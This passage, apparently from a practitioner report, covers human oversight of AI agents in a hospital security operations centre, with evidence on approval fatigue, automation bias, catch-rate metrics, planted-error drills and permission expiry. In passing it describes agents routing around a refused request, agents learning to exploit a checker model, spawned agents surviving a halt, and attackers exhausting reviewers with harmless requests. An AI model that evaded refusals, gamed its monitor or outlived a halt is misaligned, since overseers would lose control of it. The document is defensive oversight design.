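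Banstola and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from a study of 3,090 questions that 45 SOC analysts put to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help interpreting data and improving their writing, and made the decisions themselves. But they chose when to ask, so the finding may not apply to a reviewer who has to work through a queue of requests.

The SOC can look for each problem in its own records:

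| Problem | Sign |
|---|---|
| Requests outnumber reviewers | The oldest unanswered request keeps getting older |
| Each request gets less attention | Review times fall although the requests are no simpler, and reviewers stop opening the original records |
| The AI system's framing replaces judgement | Reviewers' reasons repeat the wording of the summary, and nobody asks for evidence it left out |
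| Silence counts as consent | A growing share of actions run because a timer expired |
| Emergency permissions outlast the emergency | Permissions have no end date, or stay active after the incident closes |
| Reviewers lose the skill to object | Overrides become rare, and analysts struggle to investigate an old alert without the AI system |

Overrides may also become rare because the AI system has improved, so the hospital needs planted-error tests to tell the difference.

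### What people do with permission requests

The best measurements of approval come from AI coding agents, which often ask users for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. That could be reasonable if nearly all the commands are harmless. To test how well people spot dangerous ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

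Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people approve so many requests that they stop examining them. Testers who reached fifty requests may also have been less careful from the start. At thirty requests an hour, the hospital's shift lead would reach fifty in 100 minutes.

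People also caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why its agent would now ask for approval less often, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes could not hurt them. A shift lead who expects to explain an outage to a hospital would probably do better than 13.6 per cent, though it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

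Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether fewer approval requests would help. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group decided on each action individually. They took 142 seconds on average for all 18, or about eight seconds each, and let through 40 per cent of the unrequested actions.

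Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of approval requests to 10.9, but the group let through 60 per cent of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually said yes when the assistant asked. People in every group reported feeling in control. Some of the difference may come from recruitment, because Yan added participants to the rules group after the random assignment had ended. Still, the result suggests that cutting the number of requests does not by itself make people examine the remaining ones more carefully.

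The content of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. All the reports describe failures, so they do not show how often review works.

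*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents act without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt them more often. This resembles having a person on the loop, and it may suit the shift lead better than thirty separate approvals.

For routine actions, then, a tired reviewer's approval may add little except delay. The results apply less clearly to the patient-records server, where the manager gets one request, a brief and ten minutes to think. The nearest comparison in Anthropic's data is the plan that its agent sometimes presents before starting work. Users rejected 39 per cent of those plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. They were evidently reading the plans, though they may have rejected many because they preferred another approach rather than because they saw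 a danger.

### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice from a machine, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The shift lead might isolate a harmless workstation on the agent's advice, or overlook an infected one that the agent never mentioned. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of research on this bias, much of it on aviation and process control. They found it in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not reliably prevent it.

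Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. They counted a case of automation bias when an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold but moved to the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong AI estimate.

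This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7 per cent) both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the experts' average error grew from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points under time pressure. Chance could explain that increase, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. There is firmer evidence that the experts relied more on the AI system under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown.

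Under time pressure, the AI system still reduced the average error across all images from 15.3 points to 12.2. A hospital that removed AI advice to prevent automation bias could therefore make worse decisions.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), people had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The study compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier images, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2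 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help people judge how far to trust a system. This is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it because the cadets were already better at the task in practice rounds (77 per cent correct, against 52 per cent) and the public took the test three years earlier, in 2022. Everyone worked under time pressure, so the study does not show its effect.

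Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure seems misleading, because only about half of the advice was correct, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes trials in which they already agreed with the advice and had no reason to change their answer. But people under stress do sometimes reject a correct warning. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's correct identification of it as civilian.

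Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) try to explain why nine of the studies they reviewed found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. This is encouraging for a SOC, but the review also links greater reliance on AI to uncertain predictions, mental fatigue and large amounts of data, all of which are common during an incident.

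### What carries over to incident response

The likely direction of these effects applies to incident response better than their size does. People with less time tend to rely more on advice, and people who know the work tend to rely on it less. But a pathologist or cadet can check the answer by looking at the image again, while the hospital's manager cannot see ransomware and depends on records that an attacker may have altered. Rosbach and colleagues also note that time pressure in real clinics usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown, and the same is true in a SOC.

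Expertise may carry over to a cyber incident less well than it seems to. According to *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), experienced firefighters and pilots cope with time pressure by recognising patterns from earlier cases. The provider's analysts may have seen dozens of ransomware attacks, but the hospital's duty manager may never have seen one. The manager knows from experience what the hospital needs, and is therefore probably less vulnerable to bad advice about the wards than about the attack.

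No published experiment seems to have given incident responders AI advice while varying the time pressure. Bono's phishing trial comes closest, since it rewarded analysts for speed, but it put every group under the same pressure. But practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, and blamed it on time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and growing familiarity with the tool. A few admitted that they did not always check its output. One manager said that people skip a review because the tool has been working well, and "then they skip it again and again".

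### Judge before seeing the verdict

In Bono's trial, seeing a wrong "harmless" verdict raised analysts' miss rate from 17 to 46 per cent. One remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the AI system's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, and Ziadeh and Knoche also report more appropriate use of AI when people form a hypothesis first. Time also affects reliance. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), on AI in emergency medical services, cites studies in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to look at a case before seeing its advice, and accepted the advice less blindly when they had enough time afterwards.

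At the hospital, the decision brief could hide its recommendation until the manager has entered "isolate", "wait" or "unsure". The earlier figures assume a 60 per cent chance of an attack that does $3,000 of damage a minute, so if this step takes a minute, it costs $1,800 on average. It pays for itself if it helps the manager stop just over two more wrong isolations in every hundred. Adding the step to all thirty of the shift lead's requests would add half an hour of work to a queue that is already too long, so the hospital should reserve it for important machines.

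Hiding the recommendation does not help if the brief leaves out the backup program. So someone, probably the provider's analyst, should look at the original file log and write down a likely cause before reading the brief. The analyst can do this while the SOC is trying to reach the manager, so it need not delay the decision.

Better explanations are a less reliable remedy. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an explanation tool that analysts seldom used and that did not improve their accuracy. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out. A link to the two files that will not open would therefore probably help the manager more than another paragraph of reasoning.

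### Ask for fewer and larger decisions

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer judges the first *C* requests perfectly, and after that the chance of a correct judgement on request number *n* is

1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*)

with a minimum of 20 per cent. When *C* was 25 and the software asked about every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through. When it asked about only the riskiest 64 per cent, 42 per cent got through, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. But it shows how asking more questions can reduce safety, and how an attacker could exploit this by triggering harmless requests until the reviewer stops reading.

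Many of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted AI systems to raise too many alarms rather than too few, and leave the final check to people. That makes sense for a single alert, but every extra alarm takes attention that responders may need for a real attack.

The shift lead's twenty workstation requests all concern the same program, so the agent could present them as one decision. If that decision takes ten minutes and the other ten requests take four minutes each, the total falls from 120 minutes to 50, which one person can just about manage. But a single mistake would then isolate all twenty workstations and do $10,000 of harm. The combined request should list any machine that differs from the others, such as one where the program has a different name or has not changed any files.

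Refusals also work better when they cover a purpose instead of a single command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give permissions, describes a person who refused several requests and then watched the agent try another route to the same goal. If the shift lead refuses to isolate a workstation because a nurse is using it, the agent should not then ask to disable the nurse's account.

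Refusing a request should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If the hospital's form requires a written reason for a refusal but not for an approval, a tired reviewer will approve more often. The simplest fix is to ask for one line of explanation in both cases, or in neither.

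### Decide beforehand what silence means

Some requests will go unanswered however well the hospital manages the queue. The default for those requests should be whatever does least harm, which depends on the action. For example, a workstation should go offline, because isolating it by mistake does little harm, but a restore from backup should wait, because it may overwrite good data.

The decision is harder for the patient-records server. Waiting costs $1,800 a minute, so a reviewer's answer worth $64,000 justifies waiting up to about 36 minutes after the alert. If intensive care is full, the answer is worth $320,000, which justifies waiting almost three hours. If the ransomware works six times as fast, these limits shrink to about six minutes and half an hour.

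The hospital's brief set a deadline of 02:30, twenty minutes after the alert. That is reasonable on an ordinary night but may be much too early when intensive care is full, so the chief operating officer should set a separate deadline for such nights. These deadlines allow time for someone to answer. If the SOC knows that both the manager and the deputy are unreachable, waiting only lets the damage grow.

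A default can also let a manager avoid responsibility by letting the timer run out instead of making a decision that others could criticise. The log should record "no answer" separately from "approved". The SOC should keep calling the manager after the default takes effect, because someone still has to decide whether to reverse the action.

### Second approvers, rotation and a process lead

During an attack, waiting for a second approver can cost more than the extra check saves. Suppose it takes five minutes to reach a second manager and four more for that manager to review the evidence. Those nine minutes cost $16,200 on average. The first reviewer already stops 80 per cent of wrong isolations, so even a perfect second reviewer could save only another $16,000. Some SOCs already use a second approver for work that isn't urgent. An analyst told Thurner and colleagues that his team releases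 a new playbook only after at least two people have agreed to it.

The hospital could call both managers at once, which adds less delay but wakes an extra person every time. It should instead reserve the two-person rule for decisions that are hard to undo or can wait, as it already does for disabling many accounts. The second person should see the evidence without the first person's answer, because otherwise they may simply agree. Parasuraman and Manzey found that teams as well as individuals show automation bias, which suggests that two people who read the same misleading summary may both believe it.

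Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment suggests that a fresh reviewer would do better, but even the fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Rotation cannot fix a process in which people barely read the requests from the start. There is also little evidence on how often to rotate. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* describes a test of sustained attention for network defenders, but the researchers caution that the sample size and the length of the task limit how far its results apply.

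Rotating reviewers hourly might be a sensible starting point. If each handover takes two people five minutes, an eight-hour incident needs seven handovers and 70 minutes of staff time. The hospital or its provider must also have another competent reviewer awake, which is a greater burden. An incoming reviewer knows less about the incident, so the outgoing one should point out any decision they were unsure about.

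The hospital could also appoint a process lead, who would watch how the others are working but not approve anything. This person would track queue length, expired timers and the emergency permissions in force, and could call in another reviewer or tell the SOC to pause low-priority requests. The evidence for such a role is only indirect. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, finds that clear investigation steps and modest changes to a SOC's process make analysts' work more consistent.

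A process lead role requires one person for the whole incident, and a small hospital may not be able to spare anyone at night. The provider could supply someone from a team that is not handling the attack. If that is impossible, an automatic warning when the oldest request has waited ten minutes would do part of the job. The shift lead should not also take the role, because the person handling the queue is least likely to notice that they have stopped reading the requests.

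### End emergency powers and keep skills in use

Like GitHub's old blocking rules, emergency permissions tend to stay in place unless they end automatically. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to permit almost anything, and the share of users with standing rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Users wrote these rules for convenience rather than for emergencies, but a SOC that widens an agent's authority at 03:30 will probably be just as slow to narrow it again.

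At the hospital, the chief operating officer could raise the limit from five workstations to fifty for four hours, after which it would return to five unless the officer renewed it. Renewing six such permissions at two minutes each would take twelve minutes every four hours. The SOC should send a reminder half an hour before a permission expires, so that it doesn't lapse in the middle of a recovery. The reminder should include how often the agent has used the permission, since one unused for three hours is probably no longer needed.

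Keeping people's skills in use takes more time. Each analyst could investigate one alert per shift without the AI system, then compare the result with the system's. If the investigation takes 40 minutes by hand instead of four with AI, as in the earlier example, the exercise adds 36 minutes, or 7.5 per cent of an eight-hour shift. The SOC should choose alerts that can wait and drop the exercise during a serious incident. A provider that sells its service on speed may not want to pay for this, so the hospital should require it in the contract.

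The duty IT manager needs a different kind of practice, because their job is to question an investigation rather than carry one out. Every few months, the provider could give the manager the original brief from an old incident, with the recommendation removed, and ask what evidence is missing. Half an hour per case would be enough. A manager who has done this several times is more likely to ask about a backup program at 02:15, when the brief does not mention one.

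## Check that the owner still decides

Practice with old briefs may teach the duty IT manager to ask better questions, but an auditor cannot tell from the words "human approval required" in the hospital's policy whether the manager asks them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that declaring oversight does not prove it exists. It recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct an AI system's output, what reasons they give and how long they take. It also recommends reading individual cases, because a reviewer who makes many corrections may not be correcting the right things.

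### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong recommendations the owner stopped, as a share of all the wrong ones the owner saw | Errors that nobody has discovered yet |
| Override rate against error rate | The share of recommendations the owner rejected or changed, next to the share that were wrong | Whether the owner rejected the right ones |
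| Time to override, 95th percentile | The time within which 95 per cent of overrides took effect | Calls that nobody answered |
| Time to halt | The time from the order to stop until the agent can no longer act | Other agents that it has started |
| Successful reversals | The share of rehearsals that restored the service within the time allowed | Harm done before the reversal |
| Completeness of the record | The share of required items that investigators can retrieve | How much the missing items matter |

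The catch rate is the most important of these, but to calculate it the hospital has to know which recommendations were wrong. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns AI in research laboratories, proposes recording whether staff found each defect during review, after it, or only once the work was in use. A SOC could do the same. A wrong recommendation to leave a machine connected may go unnoticed for weeks, so the latest quarter's catch rate will usually look too high.

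The override rate is easier to calculate. Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing its work. The override rate and the error rate together also limit how high the catch rate can be. If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and the owner rejects only 2 per cent of all recommendations, the owner catches at most 40 per cent of the errors.

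Even when analysts often override the AI, the override rate may not cover every kind of error. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts removed the AI agent's recommendation from 10 of the 30 reports with a "malicious" finding and 24 of the 40 with an "uncertain" finding, so they were clearly using their own judgement. But reports with a "harmless" finding contained no recommendation to remove. The override rate therefore cannot show whether analysts would notice a wrong "harmless" finding, the kind of error that influenced people most in Bono's phishing trial. The hospital still has to check a sample of closed alerts.

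Kang and colleagues measure time to override by its 95th percentile because an average hides the slow cases. If eighteen overrides take 3 minutes and two take 25, the average is about 5 minutes but the 95th percentile is 25. The log should count an unanswered call as a failure, because leaving it out would make the figure look better than it is.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of an Australian government standard, calls for kill switches that stop agents quickly and rollback that restores the last known safe state. Stopping one agent may not be enough, because the agents it started can keep running, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) report in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government. The hospital should measure how long a halt takes to stop every agent, including those started by other agents.

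Kang and colleagues would pass a record that is 95 per cent complete, although they let organisations change the threshold. A record missing one of twenty items would pass even if that item was the brief the manager read. The hospital should require a few items in every record, including the brief, the time of the decision and the name of the person who made it.

### Plant errors with known answers

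The hospital can test reviewers with planted errors instead of waiting for real mistakes to come to light. Reid and colleagues recommend mixing known-bad outputs and replays of near misses with the real requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. For an old case, someone first works out the right answer, taking as much time as they need, and the hospital then compares it with what reviewers decide under a normal workload.

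The software that carries out approved actions must recognise a planted request and refuse to execute it. The hospital should suspend the tests during a real attack. Someone outside the SOC should choose the errors, since a provider that tests its own reviewers has a reason to make them easy to spot. The errors should be ones that the hospital's fixed checks miss, because the tests are meant to show what a person adds to those checks. Ghanem also advises keeping test cases secret and changing them regularly.

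ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a harder version of this check, in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI system receives deliberately misleading information. At the hospital, the manager might refuse to isolate the server and then get a misleading message that the system's confidence is now 95 per cent. A manager who had a good reason for refusing should ask what new evidence there is.

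Asking reviewers how confident they feel is a poor way to check their judgment. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

### Two results and what to do about them

In one quarter, the hospital's owners receive 400 approval requests, 20 of which contain wrong recommendations. They reject eight requests, three with wrong recommendations and five with correct ones. They therefore catch 15 per cent of the wrong recommendations and reject only 1.3 per cent of the correct ones. This shows that they can tell the two apart to some extent, but they miss the other 17 wrong recommendations.

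In a separate drill, the duty IT managers catch 9 of 20 planted errors, or 45 per cent. With only 20 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 23 to 69 per cent.

The earlier calculation for the patient-records server assumed that a reviewer would stop 80 per cent of wrong isolations. The table uses the two measured rates instead.

| | Quarter's record | Drill | Earlier assumption |
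|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 15% | 45% | 80% |
| Average saving from review | $12,000 | $36,000 | $64,000 |
| Average cost of a 20-minute delay | $36,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Net result | $24,000 loss | Breaks even | $28,000 gain |

Review fails at 15 per cent (3 out of 20), and the small sample doesn't explain the shortfall, because the confidence interval reaches only about 38 per cent and 45 per cent is needed. The hospital should find the cause before deciding whether to remove the approval step. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them and the available intervention works. If the brief left out the backup program, the hospital needs to fix the brief. If the managers catch most of the same errors when they have an hour, they are overloaded, and the hospital could adopt Reid and colleagues' suggestion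 of a maximum workload per reviewer, with low-priority agents pausing when requests exceed it. If they miss the errors even with an hour and the full evidence, they need training or the hospital needs different managers on the rota.

Until the hospital has fixed the problem, waiting for approval is hard to justify on an ordinary night. The hospital could let software isolate the server at once, with the chief operating officer's advance authorisation, and have the manager decide whether to reconnect it. If review catches only 15 per cent of wrong isolations, it would save more than the delay costs only if it took less than seven minutes. But when intensive care is full and a wrong isolation costs $1 million, even that catch rate saves $60,000, so the hospital should keep the approval step on those nights.

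With a catch rate of 45 per cent, the hospital should keep the manager's review for now and try to improve the process. The true saving could be from about $18,000 to $55,000, and the drill did not measure the value of phoning the ward. Cutting the delay to 15 minutes would put review $9,000 ahead. The hospital should also keep testing, because narrowing the interval around the catch rate to 10 points either side would take about 95 planted errors.

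The drill result may be better than everyday performance, because people who suspect a test tend to look harder. The quarterly figure may understate how carefully people review requests involving the server, since most of the 400 requests probably concerned routine actions that got less attention. The hospital should therefore report its results for important machines separately.

### The chance that someone could intervene

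A manager who would have spotted the error is no help if nobody can reach them. Kang and colleagues, in the SecODD framework, define an intervention probability:

P_int(*s*, *t*) = Pr[a qualified person can override within *τ*, given *s* and *t*]

Here *s* is the agent's control state, such as advising or acting alone, *t* is the time, and *τ* is the longest acceptable delay. They would estimate it from logs of when people acknowledged alerts, tests of whether the override channels worked, and confirmation of who was on call, but they do not explain how to combine these records.

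One way is to multiply three shares. On weekend nights, suppose a qualified person was on duty 98 per cent of the time. When someone was on duty, the override channel worked in 99 per cent of tests. When both were in place, the person answered and completed an override within ten minutes in 80 per cent of drills. The intervention probability is then

0.98 × 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.78

The hospital should calculate this separately for weekdays, when the answer may be much higher. It should also run some drills from start to finish with the normal phone and login systems switched off, because a real attack may disable both at once. Twenty successful drills in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

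What counts as an override also matters, because a person may be too late to prevent an automatic isolation but still able to reverse it. Kang and colleagues count their clock scenario as a failure of human control because the agent alerted people only after it had revoked every login.

The intervention probability does not show whether the person would make the right choice. If someone reaches a manager on 78 per cent of nights, and managers catch 45 per cent of errors when reached, the hospital stops only 35 per cent of errors. Review then saves $28,000, which is less than the delay costs.

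Kang and colleagues also use the probability to assess responsibility after an incident. Their score for the organisation that deployed the agent is

*L* = *α* × (1 if the action was outside its limits) + *β* × (1 − P_int) + *γ* × (1 if the organisation broke a safe-harbor condition)

with weights that policymakers choose. The score is not meant for calculating damages. The middle term is useful, though, because the organisation's share of responsibility rises when nobody had a realistic chance to intervene. That makes it harder to blame a manager who received the call too late.

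### Check whether a second AI system makes the same mistakes

Some organisations will want a second AI system to check the first. Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio to test whether the two tend to miss the same things:

*ρ* = share of all cases in which an error gets past both / (first system's error rate × checker's miss rate on planted errors)

Suppose the first system misjudges 50 of 1,000 alerts, and the checker misses 20 per cent of errors that people planted separately. If the two systems' mistakes were unrelated, about 10 errors would get through. If 30 get through, *ρ* is 30/10, or 3. The checker is then missing 60 per cent of the first system's errors, so the hospital cannot rely on the 20 per cent figure from the planted errors.

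A ratio of 1 means the failures look independent, and a ratio below 1 means the checker is especially good at finding the first system's errors. To judge whether the checker is good overall, the hospital also needs to look at the miss rate, because a checker that misses 90 per cent of every kind of error still has a ratio of 1. The planted errors must also be about as hard to find as the real ones, because easier planted errors would raise the ratio.

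Ghanem would calculate the ratio separately for each type of error and repeat the test whenever either model changes. Reid and colleagues add that a checking model may tend to agree with the system it judges, and that an agent trained on the checker's scores may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. The hospital should therefore ask its vendor whether the checker's scores are used to train the agent.

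### Could sampling replace approval?

Ghanem hypothesizes that when software takes many actions, all within fixed limits, people will catch more errors by checking a sample afterwards than by approving each action beforehand. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

An analyst who checks a random 40 of the hospital's 400 actions and recognises 90 per cent of the errors in them will find about two of the 20 errors, fewer than the three that the owners stopped. To match the owners, the analyst must check about 67 actions. That may still be practical, because 400 approvals at four minutes each take almost 27 hours, and the same time would allow about 24 minutes for each of the 67 checks.

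Sampling finds errors only after the software has acted. The delay matters little if the software wrongly isolated an office workstation, but a great deal if it restored a server from the wrong backup. Still, one error found in a sample may reveal a faulty rule that caused ten others. Much of the apparent benefit of sampling may come from finding such rules, or from the limits on the software, which would reduce the harm even if nobody checked a sample.

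An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would give analysts the same stream of simulated incidents, with the same errors and the same total time for review, and randomly assign them to one of three arrangements:

1. They approve every action before it runs.
2. The software acts within fixed limits, and they check a random sample.
3. The software acts within the same limits, and nobody checks until the end.

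Each arrangement would run at perhaps 10, 30 and 60 actions an hour. The researchers would count the errors found and the correct actions that people blocked, and measure the harm done before anyone reversed an error. A fourth group could approve every action under the same limits, to show how much of any difference came from the limits alone.

Ghanem says the hypothesis would fail if approval kept its catch rate as the number of actions rose. But approval could hold steady at 15 per cent while sampling did better, so a direct comparison of the two should decide. Yan's experiment is only indirect evidence, because nobody in it checked a sample. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual, so a result from working analysts would be particularly valuable.

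UK data protection law may limit sampling. According to *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, a summary of draft guidance by the law firm Burges Salmon, occasional spot checks do not count as human involvement in decisions about people, because some decisions go unchecked. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* explains that the special rules cover decisions made solely by automated means that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Isolating a workstation would rarely have such an effect, but suspending a nurse whom the software flags for possibly leaking records might, so a person should consider each such case.

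### An exercise that tests authority

Many cyber exercises test whether staff can find and stop an attack. To test whether staff still have authority over the AI system, the hospital has to give them a reason to disagree with it and see whether their disagreement changes what happens. The hospital should use a copy of the patient-records server and appoint someone who can stop the exercise at once. The SOC should not know the date in advance.

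| Event | What should happen | A sign that authority is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The duty IT manager does not answer | The SOC calls the deputy after five minutes, and the deputy decides | The deputy asks the chief executive for permission |
| The brief says ransomware is 95 per cent likely, but the change records show a new backup program | The manager or analyst asks about backups and refuses to isolate the server | The manager approves without asking for evidence, or the SOC isolates the server despite the refusal |
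| The team isolates the server anyway, and the command to reconnect it reports success but wards still cannot open records | Someone checks with a ward, switches to a manual method and tells clinical staff how long it will take | The SOC closes the incident because the software reports success |
| The manager orders the agent to stop | The agent loses access within the time allowed, and the timers that end each isolation keep running | Only the vendor can stop it, or stopping it leaves machines cut off |

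The second event is the most revealing. A manager who approves the isolation may have lacked information, but one who refuses and then gives way when the provider's shift lead objects has a different problem. Both will appear in the log as approvals, so an observer needs to listen to the calls to tell them apart.

The hospital should tell staff beforehand that it is testing the arrangements rather than looking for someone to blame. If a deputy phones the chief executive because the last deputy who acted alone got into trouble, the chief executive has to fix that.

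### Questions after a real incident

Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished case from the records: what happened and why, what evidence people used, and where someone could have intervened. At the hospital, somebody who did not work on the incident should try this first. If they cannot work out who decided to isolate the server, the record has failed, whatever its completeness score. The review should then answer these questions:

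- Who made each important decision, and did they have the authority to make it?
- What did they see, what did the brief leave out, and how long did they have?
- When was the last moment at which a person could have prevented the harm?
- Did anyone disagree with the AI system, and what happened when they did?
- For each automatic action, which permission covered it, and were its conditions met?
- Did the reversal restore the service for the people using it, as well as the machine?
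- Who could have prevented each mistake, and do they have the power and the budget to prevent the next one?

The hospital should ask the same questions about some incidents that ended well. A manager who approved a correct isolation in eight seconds without opening the brief was lucky, and the hospital couldn't tell that from the outcome alone.

### When to widen, renew or withdraw permission

The Australian Signals Directorate wants agents' autonomy to grow only as confidence and assurance mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. That leaves each organisation to decide how much evidence justifies giving an agent more autonomy.

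A quarter without mistakes is weak evidence that the software is reliable. If the hospital's software isolates 50 workstations a year, it will isolate about 12 in the 90 days before its permission expires. Software that was wrong one time in five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of getting all 12 right. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 2 per cent, the hospital would need 149 correct isolations in a row, which would take about three years. It can collect evidence faster by running the software in shadow mode and replaying old incidents.

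The hospital could use the following rule:

- **Widen** one limit at a time, for example from five workstations to ten. The shadow-mode results must meet an error rate that the chief operating officer set beforehand, every recent reversal and halt test must have succeeded, and someone outside the SOC must have checked the evidence. The chief operating officer then signs the change. Ghanem would likewise record each widening against the person who made it.
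- **Renew** the existing limits only after looking at the record since the last renewal. If nobody renews the permission in time, the software may only recommend actions.
- **Withdraw** permission at once if the agent exceeds its limits, a reversal or halt fails, or a required record is missing. Two wrong isolations in a quarter, or any change of model, should also return the agent to recommending until it passes the tests again.

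The shift lead and the duty IT manager can suspend a permission without asking anyone, but only the chief operating officer can restore it. Restoring is more restricted because a mistake there could disable machines across the hospital, while a mistaken suspension only slows the response somewhat for a night.

If reviewers catch only a small share of errors, the approval step is weak. That alone is not a reason to widen the agent's permission, because it doesn't show that the agent is reliable.
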